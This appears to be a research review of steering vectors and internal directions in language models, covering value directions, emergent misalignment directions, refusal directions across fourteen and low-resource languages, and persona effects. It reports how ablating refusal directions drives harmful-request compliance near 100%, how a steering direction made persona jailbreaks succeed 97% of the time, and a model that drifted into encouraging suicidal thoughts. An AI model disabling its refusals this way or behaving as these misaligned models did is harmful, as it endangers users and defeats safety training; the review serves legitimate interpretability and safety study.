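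The researchers built a steering vector for each of the 20 values and subtracted the average vector from each, which removed their common component. They computed the cosines for all 190 pairs and measured how well the ranking of the cosines matched the prediction. This is a form of RSA in which the items are values and a theory takes the place of the second context. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. The last column shows how much steering raised the rate at which the original model chose the answer expressing the target value.

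| Source of the vectors | Rank correlation, original model | Rank correlation, instruction-tuned model | Gain from steering (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features of the activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Gradient descent on the model's answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Optimization on preferred answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |

The vectors optimized for behavior changed the model's answers almost as much as the others, but their arrangement had little relation to Schwartz's circle. Very different directions can evidently push a model toward the same answer. So if researchers optimize a steering vector separately in each of two contexts, a low cosine similarity between the vectors is weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms in those contexts. The researchers may have found two of the many directions that work. Vectors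 that matched the circle better had more predictable effects on other values, tending to strengthen compatible ones and weaken opposing ones.

The match to the circle is moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.51 that accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The researchers report a p-value below $10^{-13}$, but this assumes that the 190 pairs are independent when they come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values and recalculating the correlation would be a fairer test. Many of the source arguments also have several value labels, so neighboring values can share examples, which would make their vectors more similar. When the researchers favored examples with a single label, the correlations fell but stayed statistically significant. The contrast between methods also held with new examples and with paraphrased text.

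Abootorabi and colleagues ran a similar test on moral foundations, which the theory divides into two categories: those that protect individuals and those that bind groups together. When the foundations' vectors were computed as differences in means, their average cosine similarity was about 0.1 higher within categories than between them. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this division, but that result doesn't rule out a small effect. Six foundations can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so the lowest p-value that test could give was 0.10. The two studies also used somewhat different lists of foundations.

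Both studies mostly compare different values with each other, but testing whether a value is one trait requires comparing the same value across contexts. For example, a researcher would estimate the honesty direction in English and in French, then compare the cosine between the two with two baselines. The cosine between directions estimated from separate halves of the same language's data would give the ceiling, and the cosine between honesty in English and, say, loyalty in French would show how similar two different values are across the languages.

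RSA would require several values. The researcher would estimate all 20 directions in each language, compute the 190 pairwise cosines within each language, and correlate the two lists. A high correlation would mean that the values relate to each other in similar ways in both languages, but the directions themselves could still differ. For example, both sets could match Schwartz's circle perfectly while every French direction was at right angles to its English counterpart.

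### Is there one direction for misalignment?

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behavior after narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start praising dictators in unrelated conversations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used differences in means to extract misalignment directions from models trained on different data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the models had converged on a common representation, which would suggest that misalignment is one trait however a model acquires it.

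Li and colleagues dispute this. They extracted directions from models trained on more varied data, including data they had rewritten in another format without changing the content. For example, they turned bad advice about donating blood into a Python function.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
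| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The high cosines hold up for training data in the form of advice or ordinary chat, but they don't extend to code.

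The researchers also tried ablation on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. Since the two directions are nearly at right angles, we might have expected the second ablation to have little effect. Perhaps the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that suppresses misaligned answers in the medical model. But the comparison doesn't include ablating a random direction, so the increase might also be a side effect of any disruption to the activations.

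The low cosines may partly reflect noise. Training on advice tended to produce more misalignment than training on the same content in code, and an average over fewer misaligned answers is less reliable. Li and colleagues report how much each cosine varied across layers, but that doesn't show how similar two directions would be if each were computed from half of a code-trained model's answers. If the cosine between those two directions were only 0.2, a cosine near zero with the medical direction would be weak evidence that the code and medical directions differ.

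Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads according to how similar a prompt is to the training data. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the center of the training data. The farther away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. On this account, a model trained on bad advice acquires a tendency that weakens in less familiar contexts. The contexts could still share a common feature if distance determines how active it is.

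*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) gives evidence for such a feature. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a subspace of four directions for each of four domains, including code and sports. The average overlap between domains, measured by squared cosines, was 0.513 (angles of about 45 degrees), compared with an expected 0.00078 for random subspaces.

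That random baseline is too easy to beat here, because the prompts described the speaker in similar terms in every domain. Nadaf built subspaces for writing style in the same way, and these overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. But the reckless–cautious subspaces don't just represent style, because their common part lay mostly outside the common part of the style subspaces.

The interventions are more convincing. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, so it may have prevented broad misalignment by blocking that learning altogether.

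Nadaf also reports a similarity of 0.90 between directions from separately trained misaligned models, against a baseline of 0.11. The published misaligned models in the study were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and Li and colleagues also found high cosines for this kind of data. The two studies differ mainly about code. Nadaf found the overlap for code in a model before any harmful training, whereas Li and colleagues found low cosines in models after training. Both results can be right if a model has a reckless persona that covers code but training on insecure code barely activates it. In Nadaf's own experiments, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, no more often than models trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

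## Steering and removing directions across languages

Nadaf's interventions were better evidence for a common feature than the overlap between subspaces, because they changed what the model did. Researchers can test a value across languages in a similar way, by estimating a direction from examples in one language and then adding it to the activations, or removing it, while the model answers in another language. If the direction matters only in the language it came from, behavior in the other language should stay the same.

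If refusals in English and Thai share a cause, adding an English refusal direction should make the model refuse requests in Thai, and removing it should stop the model's usual refusals in Thai. Removal is the stronger test, since adding the direction doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on it.

The same change can mean more in one language than in another. A model that already complies with 90% of harmful requests in some language can rise by only 10 points. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore divides the change by the room left for it,

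$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}},$$

where $c$ is the share of harmful requests the model complies with. A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give 0.5. The formula also magnifies noise when little room is left, since a drop from 90% to 85% gives −0.5.

### Controls

Any large change to a model's activations will affect its output. Steering with a random direction of equal size shows how much of the effect comes from size alone, and steering with a related but wrong direction shows whether the effect is specific. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used both controls on a mathematics benchmark in 12 languages. Steering each language with its own direction gave an average score of 65.87, compared with 63.59 for the nearest language's direction, 62.43 for a random direction, and 62.10 for the farthest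 language's direction. The nearest language's direction gave about a third of the gain over random that a language's own direction gave, and the farthest language's direction gave no gain.

Researchers also have to check that the model still writes sensible text. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a model that produced gibberish after losing a direction might seem more compliant. Gibberish is less of a problem when researchers add a refusal direction, because they expect more refusals and gibberish would make that increase look smaller.

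### Steering without the natural state

Steering can pass these controls and still work differently from the model's ordinary processing. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on two simple tasks, translating English words into Spanish with a Llama model and putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. In a control version, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by adding a steering vector built from the model's activity on correct prompts.

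In Llama, the vector that worked was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for a correct prompt and its shuffled version. In Qwen, it was 77 times as long. For comparison, the researchers copied the correct prompt's activations into the layer in question and every later layer.

| Change made at one layer | Share of the reference effect, Llama | Share of the reference effect, Qwen |
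|---|---|---|
| Add the full steering vector | 82% | 54% |
| Add the vector, shrunk to the natural size | 2% | 1% |
| Copy in the correct prompt's activation | −2% | 1% |

The full vector evidently did not work by recreating the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer. Its effect was at least specific in Llama, where comparison directions of the same length did little. In Qwen, however, three related but wrong directions worked slightly better than the right one, and a random direction had about a third of the right one's effect. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, in settings they had chosen because steering worked well there, and neither task concerns values.

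They also give an example of an intervention that does change a state the model uses. They trained a model to solve a puzzle by writing down its current position after every move, then changed its internal record of one position without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equally complex random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A refusal direction has no such rule for what should happen next, so researchers can't check as precisely whether later layers use it as they normally would.

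In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under fairly general assumptions that steered activations almost never match those that any prompt would produce. The number of possible prompts is limited, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one point almost certainly won't produce another. Even a tiny difference counts as a mismatch in this proof, but the researchers also searched for matching prompts in three models and found none that came close. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that steering in a straight line gives less natural outputs than steering along the curved region where the model's activations normally lie.

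If adding a large refusal vector makes a model refuse in two languages, the vector may be overwhelming the model in both, which would not show how the model normally refuses in either. Removing the direction is less open to this objection because it takes out only what the model itself produced, but the remaining activation may also be unlike those the model normally produces.

### One refusal direction or several

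In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. The result suggested that refusal, at least in English, had a single internal cause.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found cones of up to five dimensions, made up of directions that control refusal, in every model it tested. Combining a cone's basis directions in any positive amounts gives another direction that controls refusal, so the direction Arditi and colleagues found may be one of many.

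*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven types of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, declining to answer an incomplete question, and wrongly declining a harmless request. The directions for different types typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma 2 made it refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. For example, one direction made it emphasize that it wasn't human, and another made it give short expressions of confusion.

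The results for removal were less uniform. Removing the direction for safety refusals stopped most refusals of that kind, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests it couldn't fulfill or that were missing information. On a test set that pooled the types, removing the direction for a single type usually had a small effect, while removing a direction estimated from all eleven types had a large effect in all three models. Joad and colleagues conclude that the types share a core but also have parts of their own. They found the same pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of features. Some features were active in refusals of every type, and many others in only one or two types.

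Even within English, adding different directions to a model's activations can produce the same behavior. So if an English and a Chinese direction both cause refusals in Chinese, that alone doesn't show that they are the same direction. And a single direction that transfers between languages may carry only part of what the model uses to refuse in each language.

### Refusal in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Polish and Yoruba. Without any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of the harmful requests in English, 57% in Yoruba and no more than 8% in any other language. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% in English and 83% in Yoruba.

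When the researchers removed the English refusal direction from models in four families, compliance rose sharply in every language. To test whether this effect was specific to English, they repeated the experiment on three models with directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Removing any one of these directions also brought compliance close to 90% or higher in the other languages, except Yoruba. Adding the English, German or Thai direction instead reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages.

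Wang and colleagues report no random-direction control for these experiments in the main text, but general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results. Such damage would have to make the model comply when they removed the direction and refuse when they added it. They also rejected candidate directions that disturbed the model's other predictions too much. These experiments are the best evidence so far that a language model's refusals have a shared cause across contexts, because they both remove and add the direction, cover several models, and show transfer from more than one source language.

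A similar result holds for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that refusal directions transferred from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the refusal directions for different languages being nearly parallel in each model. But the activations for harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English, which they think is why a model may comply with a request in another language after refusing it in English. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when each activation is close to its own group and far from the other.

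The parallel directions explain the transfer well, but weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests does not explain much of the difference in refusal rates. In Llama, the silhouette score, which measures this separation, was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Yoruba requests were therefore better separated than German ones, yet the model complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

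It isn't obvious why the directions should be parallel, since a model could arrange the same requests in the same way in two languages but along different directions, as in the earlier example of rotated activations. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, studied this with small models trained on artificial languages. The models gave translated sentences a similar arrangement in their middle layers, but used the same directions for both languages only when the training data had enough sentences that mixed the two. If real models behave the same way, a direction should transfer less well to languages that are rare in the training data.

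### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in Wang and colleagues' study with clearly scarce resources for training language models. Ivanova extended the experiment to Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik, using the model Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, depending on which language's refusal direction Ivanova removed.

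| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English direction transferred to all three other languages. The Belarusian direction transferred to English and Tajik, but its effect on Bashkir was within sampling error. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any language, including their own. Removing the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik unchanged at 92.0%.

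One explanation is that the model doesn't use the same refusal mechanism in Bashkir and Tajik as in English. Another is that it does, but refuses too rarely in these languages for researchers to estimate the mechanism's direction from their data. Suppose refused requests lie 10 units from harmless ones along the refusal direction, while harmful requests that the model accepts don't differ from harmless ones along it. In English, where the model refuses about 95% of harmful requests, the average harmful request would be 9.5 units from the average harmless one. In Bashkir, where it refuses about 12%, the distance would be only 1.2 units, and differences in topic or wording could easily dominate the estimate. Leaving out the accepted requests would avoid this problem, but few examples would remain.

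Removing each direction in Bashkir can help distinguish these explanations. If Bashkir has a separate refusal mechanism, removing the English direction should have little effect on refusals in Bashkir, while removing Bashkir's own direction should stop them. If the Bashkir direction is just poorly estimated, removing the English direction should reduce those refusals more than removing the Bashkir one.

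The results favor the explanation that the estimate was poor. Removing the English direction cut refusals of harmful requests by 81% in Bashkir, from 12.1% to 2.3%, and by 89% in Tajik. Adding it raised refusals from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik. The model's few refusals in these languages therefore seem to depend on the same direction as its English refusals.

Some of the Tajik results also suggest a shared feature. Although Ivanova says that the Tajik direction has no reliable effect anywhere, removing it raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. The confidence intervals are only a few points wide, so chance in the choice of test requests can't explain these changes. The Tajik direction seems to include part of the shared feature. Removing it may have changed nothing in Tajik because the model refuses only the few most blatant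 requests in that language.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives independent reasons to expect poor estimates of steering directions. Across 36 datasets about a chat model's behavior and personality, steering worked more reliably when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along the steering direction. In Ivanova's data, the silhouette score, a measure of class separation, was 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was nearly at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova used but more similar to it in later layers, while the Tajik direction was most similar to the English one in earlier layers. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss one that two languages share.

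The Bashkir direction is harder to explain as noise alone. Removing it made the model refuse more often, lowering compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 72.2%. The direction might include something that ordinarily discourages refusal, or removing any direction might have this effect in a language the model handles poorly. Ivanova did not test random directions, so we can't tell. The study also covers only one model and relies on machine translation, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of related languages. If the translations obscured what made some requests harmful, they would have both lowered the refusal rate and weakened the estimated directions.

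Even if the mechanism is shared, the strength of the tendency to refuse varies by language. Before any intervention, this model refused about 95% of harmful requests in English and 8% in Tajik. A single internal cause can produce very different behavior across languages when it is rarely active in some of them, which is the reverse of multiple realizability.

### Moral judgments in six languages

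Models express values in their moral judgments as well as in refusing harmful requests. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The current version covers 13 models, which had to reason step by step about whether an action was permissible or which action to take. Their judgments varied considerably with the language. On dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, the models matched the human answers best in English, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.75, compared with 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

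These scores don't directly measure whether a model has different values in different languages. People's answers also differ between languages, so a model with constant values could match one group better than another. Scores could also differ because the model understands English better.

The models' explanations differed less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another language model classify the explanations written by the highest-scoring model. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where the explanations relied more on duties. But a written explanation may not reflect the process that produced the verdict, and similar explanations could have different internal causes.

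Farid and colleagues report "little evidence of a shared value structure across languages" from a narrower analysis. They tested whether a model's choices in a dilemma could be predicted from the moral values of the people who had judged it, as measured by a questionnaire. Concern for care didn't predict the choices in any of the six languages, and concern for fairness was negatively associated with them in English but positively in Spanish. These results show that the models' choices don't consistently follow the values of the human judges. The models could still have a value of their own that is shared across languages, since such a value might have little to do with the questionnaire.

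A model can use the same refusal mechanism across languages and still show these differences, partly because moral dilemmas seldom call for a refusal. Either answer, "permissible" or "impermissible", does what the user asked, so the refusal direction may play no part in the verdict. Wang and colleagues also describe refusal as a step that comes after the model has recognized harm, citing Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The refusal step can therefore be the same in two languages even if the model assesses harm differently in each.

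For example, suppose a model refuses whenever a harm score exceeds 0.5, and one direction carries that score in every language. The model scores a request 0.9 in English but only 0.3 in Tajik, where it misses an important word, so it refuses only in English. Removing the direction still stops refusals in both languages, and adding enough of it causes refusals in both. The model's verdict on whether a nurse may lie to comfort a patient might depend on how much weight it gives to honesty and to kindness, and those weights could differ between English and Tajik without affecting the harm score.

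Farid and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so they cannot say whether the verdicts differ because the model weighs the same considerations differently or because it represents different considerations. Steering the activations could help distinguish these possibilities. If adding an English fairness direction changed verdicts in Spanish as it does in English, the two languages would share at least one feature that affects moral judgment, even if the model ordinarily gives it different weight in each. Steering directions for Chinese social values worked in five other languages, which suggests that such transfer is possible even where the model's expressed preferences vary.

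## Default, prompted and role-played values

Contexts can also differ in why the model expresses a value. A model may give benevolent advice because it was trained to tend that way, because it was prompted to value benevolence, or because it is playing a kindly nurse. *Personascope: measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas* defines a persona as the character a model is speaking as, with its own goals, beliefs and values, and distinguishes this persona from the underlying model. If the nurse's benevolence and the model's default benevolence have the same internal cause, tests on one are evidence about the other.

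*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares default ("intrinsic") values with prompted ones. Models answered 26,334 opening questions from real users' conversations with chatbots, both with an empty system prompt and with one that told them to hold one of the ten values in Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power or achievement. The researchers drew these prompts at random from 500 wordings. One read "You value Stimulation" and added a definition.

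GPT-4o-mini then labeled each response as expressing the value or not, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample. Within each condition, the researchers subtracted the mean activation of responses that didn't express the value from the mean of those that did, using all the tokens of each response. This gave a default vector and a prompted vector for each value at every layer. Both means behind a prompted vector come from responses to system prompts, so the presence of a system prompt does not itself explain the difference between them.

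### Splitting a vector into shared and unique parts

To find what the default vector $d$ has that the prompted vector $p$ lacks, Han and colleagues removed its projection onto $p$:

$$d_{\text{unique}} = d - \frac{d \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p.$$

The remainder is at right angles to $p$. Swapping the two vectors in the formula gives the unique part of $p$.

Han and colleagues plot the cosines between default and prompted vectors as heat maps and describe them as positive at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, the cosine between two random directions would typically be about 0.017 in magnitude. Removing the prompted vectors' projection onto the default vectors took away 32–73% of their norm, or length. If this means that their length fell by 32–73%, the cosines were between about 0.73 and 0.96. If it means that the removed part was 32–73% as long as the original vector,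 the cosines were between 0.32 and 0.73. Either way, the vectors are far more similar than random directions would be, but they are not identical.

The term "unique part" can be misleading. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, let the first number carry the value, and let the second register that the user wants personal advice, a topic where the value often comes up. Suppose the prompted vector is (5, 0), which is purely the value, and the default vector is (3, 4), which mixes value and topic. Their cosine is 0.6. The default vector's unique part is (0, 4), which has nothing to do with the value. But the prompted vector's unique part is

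$$(5, 0) - 0.6 \times (3, 4) = (3.2,\ -2.4).$$

It keeps 64% of the push toward the value, although the prompted vector contained no feature that the default one lacked.

Something similar could happen in the real data. Without a value prompt, whether a response expresses a value probably depends heavily on the question. For achievement, the researchers' example of a response that expresses the value is a reply to someone who wants a higher salary, while their example of one that doesn't is a reply to someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity.

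Han and colleagues also traced the vectors to single neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. To sort the neurons, the researchers

1. projected each neuron's vector onto the plane that contains the default and prompted vectors;
2. kept the neurons with the longest projections, for example the top 15%;
3. found the direction in the plane that best fits both vectors together, and the line at right angles to it, which points toward the default vector at one end and the prompted vector at the other;
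4. labeled a neuron as shared, default-only or prompted-only if its projection lay within 30 degrees of the corresponding direction.

Finding some shared neurons this way is weak evidence of overlap, because a projection pointing in a random direction in the plane would have a one-in-six chance of counting as shared. The shared neurons are also not always specific to one value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper lists the same three for conformity and power. The shared neurons' effect on behavior is more informative.

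### Steering with each part

The researchers steered models with each vector and gave them the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz developed to measure people's values, in English and four translations. All the vectors came from English responses. The models answered on a six-point scale in one version and freely in a second, where another model scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the rise in score for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged across the ten values.

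| Vector added | Six-point scale, English | Six-point scale, five languages | Free answers, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.86 | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Unique part of default | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Unique part of prompted | 1.31 | 1.62 | 0.52 |

On the six-point scale, the prompted vector kept most of its effect when reduced to its unique part, while the default vector lost most of its effect. Shortening can't explain the difference, because both vectors lose the same proportion of their length, which depends only on the angle between them. Han and colleagues infer that prompted vectors carry additional information. The toy example produces the same pattern without additional information, as long as the default vector is less pure than the prompted one. The difference nearly vanished for free answers, where each unique part kept about half of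 its full vector's effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the difference persisted for free answers in English, where the default vector's unique part had no positive effect and the prompted vector's unique part kept about half of the full vector's effect.

The researchers used questionnaire results to choose the layer and strength of steering, so the questionnaire scores are somewhat inflated. They also tested the vectors on 2,973 dilemmas not used for this choice. In one, a team leader must decide whether to ask a colleague with troubles at home to work overtime. A judge model compared each steered response with an unsteered one and chose the one that expressed the value more strongly. Both kinds of vector made the models express the target value more, and the prompted vectors had a slightly larger effect. The effect weakened only moderately in translation.

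Transfer between languages was much worse in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its default vectors raised questionnaire scores by 0.80 in English but lowered them by 1.61 in Korean.

The neurons gave similar results. Amplifying the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raised English questionnaire scores by 1.28, compared with 0.66 for the prompted-only neurons and 0.03 for the default-only ones. The ranking was the same in Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller gaps, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B all three sets had about the same effect. So in the two larger models, what default and prompted values have in common seems to account for most of the effect. The researchers did not switch any neurons off, so their results show which neurons can produce a value, but the model may ordinarily rely on others.

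### Word choice and obedience

Han and colleagues think the part unique to default values makes the vocabulary of responses more varied. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B with it, 40% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20% for the part unique to prompted values. The prompted part promoted a few keywords and even their translations, such as the Russian word for "success" when the value was achievement.

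Value prompts usually name the value, which might explain the repetition. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that only described behavior, such as a habit of seeking out difficult tasks. The resulting vectors still favored a much narrower vocabulary than the default ones. However, the responses themselves differed little in the other two main models, at 40% against 37% in Llama-3.1-8B and with almost no difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The diversity scores also lack an unsteered baseline, so a vector might score high only because it hardly pushes toward the value and leaves the model's vocabulary as varied as before.

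A prompted vector captures instruction following as well as the value. Under an achievement prompt, a response that expresses achievement has also done what the prompt asked, and one that doesn't has ignored it. Some common direction across values was therefore to be expected. When the researchers subtracted the default vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values, the differences had an average cosine of 0.476 with one another, so prompting seems to change the vectors in a similar way whatever the value.

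Steering with the common direction had a large effect outside the domain of values. The researchers gave models harmful requests under system prompts that cast them as, for example, a coder for a crime syndicate. On one set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B's reported rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3% with the prompts alone to 97.2% with steering at a strength of 10. At a strength of 4, the rate for a single prompt was 42.5%.

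If the direction represented obedience in general, steering along it should also have helped the models follow ordinary instructions. When an instruction specified the gender of a person in a translation, steering raised accuracy slightly, from 46% to 52% in Llama. But on a test of simple constraints, such as including a keyword or using a certain format, Llama's accuracy fell from 30% to 15%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's also fell by about half. Only Qwen2.5-7B improved, by two points. Han and colleagues conclude that steering adjusts what a model can already do and doesn't give it new skills. That explains why accuracy might not rise, but it doesn't explain the drop by half. The direction may have more to do with taking on the role in the system prompt than with obeying instructions.

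### Trait directions under different personas

The prompts in this experiment named a value but didn't specify the rest of the character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, also from ICML 2026, used full personas and extracted trait vectors again under each one. It found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends materially on the persona, and that the differences are consistent across traits and personas. Vectors that differed also had different steering effects and were not equally useful as probes. The paper warns that probes and steering vectors from the default assistant may work less well as a model moves away from that persona, which is when developers most need to monitor it.

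The simplest way a persona could leave a value intact is by adding the same vector to every activation. This would not change the trait vector, because the added vector cancels in a difference in means. If the trait vectors with and without the persona differ by more than estimation error, this possibility is ruled out, and the persona must change how activations with the trait differ from activations without it.

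That change may not involve the trait itself. An assertive pirate and an assertive librarian write different sentences, so a difference in means reflects their wording as well as their assertiveness. Researchers could remove this source of difference by having the model read the same responses under each persona, as Nadaf did with reckless and cautious speakers. They would also need split-half estimates for each persona, because the link with behavior does not rule out noise. A vector estimated from few or inconsistent examples would point in a different direction, steer poorly and make a poor probe.

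*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a vector for a trait from contrasting prompts, then scores the model by where its activations under a neutral prompt fall along that vector. These scores were substantially more stable than those from existing methods, even when the researchers varied the questionnaire or the role-play. This result is compatible with the previous finding, though they seem to conflict, because a model's position along one vector can stay much the same while the direction that best separates its assertive responses from the rest changes.

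### Distance from the Assistant

Personas differ in how far they take a model from its usual behavior. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers discarded responses that did not express the role and averaged the model's activations over the rest. They also averaged its activations when it answered as itself.

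The roles varied most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant was near the very end of this line. On a scale where the roles range from 0 to 1, it was only 0.03 from the edge. On each of the next nine lines of greatest variation, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer edge. To get a measure that works the same way in any model, Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as

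$$a = \bar{x}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{x}_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{roles}}$ averages the vectors for roles that the model fully played. An activation's position on the axis is $x \cdot a / \|a\|$, and a lower number means that the model is farther from its default persona.

The axis also affects behavior. Steering toward the Assistant reinforced helpful and harmless behavior. Steering slightly away made the models more likely to fully adopt a role, and steering further away often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

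Where personas fall on this axis matters when testing a value across them, because a persona prompt may hardly change the context. When Lu and colleagues assigned roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically still identified themselves as language models while doing the job. If a researcher finds the same honesty direction under ten such roles, the model may have been in nearly the same state all ten times. Finding it under ten roles spread along the axis would be much stronger evidence that honesty is one trait across contexts.

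The default context can also change without a persona prompt. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the Assistant end, but emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range on the axis mitigated this. Researchers who fit a probe on answers to opening questions, like those in Han and colleagues' data, might therefore be applying it to a persona outside its training data by the twentieth turn of the same chat.

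A value direction may also contain part of the Assistant Axis, in which case steering along it changes the persona as well as the value. Han and colleagues' common direction probably does, because adding it made persona-based jailbreaks succeed more often, and Lu and colleagues associate moving away from the Assistant with the same effect. Computing the cosine between the two directions in one model would show how much they overlap. If the overlap is large, researchers could remove the axis from the value vectors and repeat the comparison.

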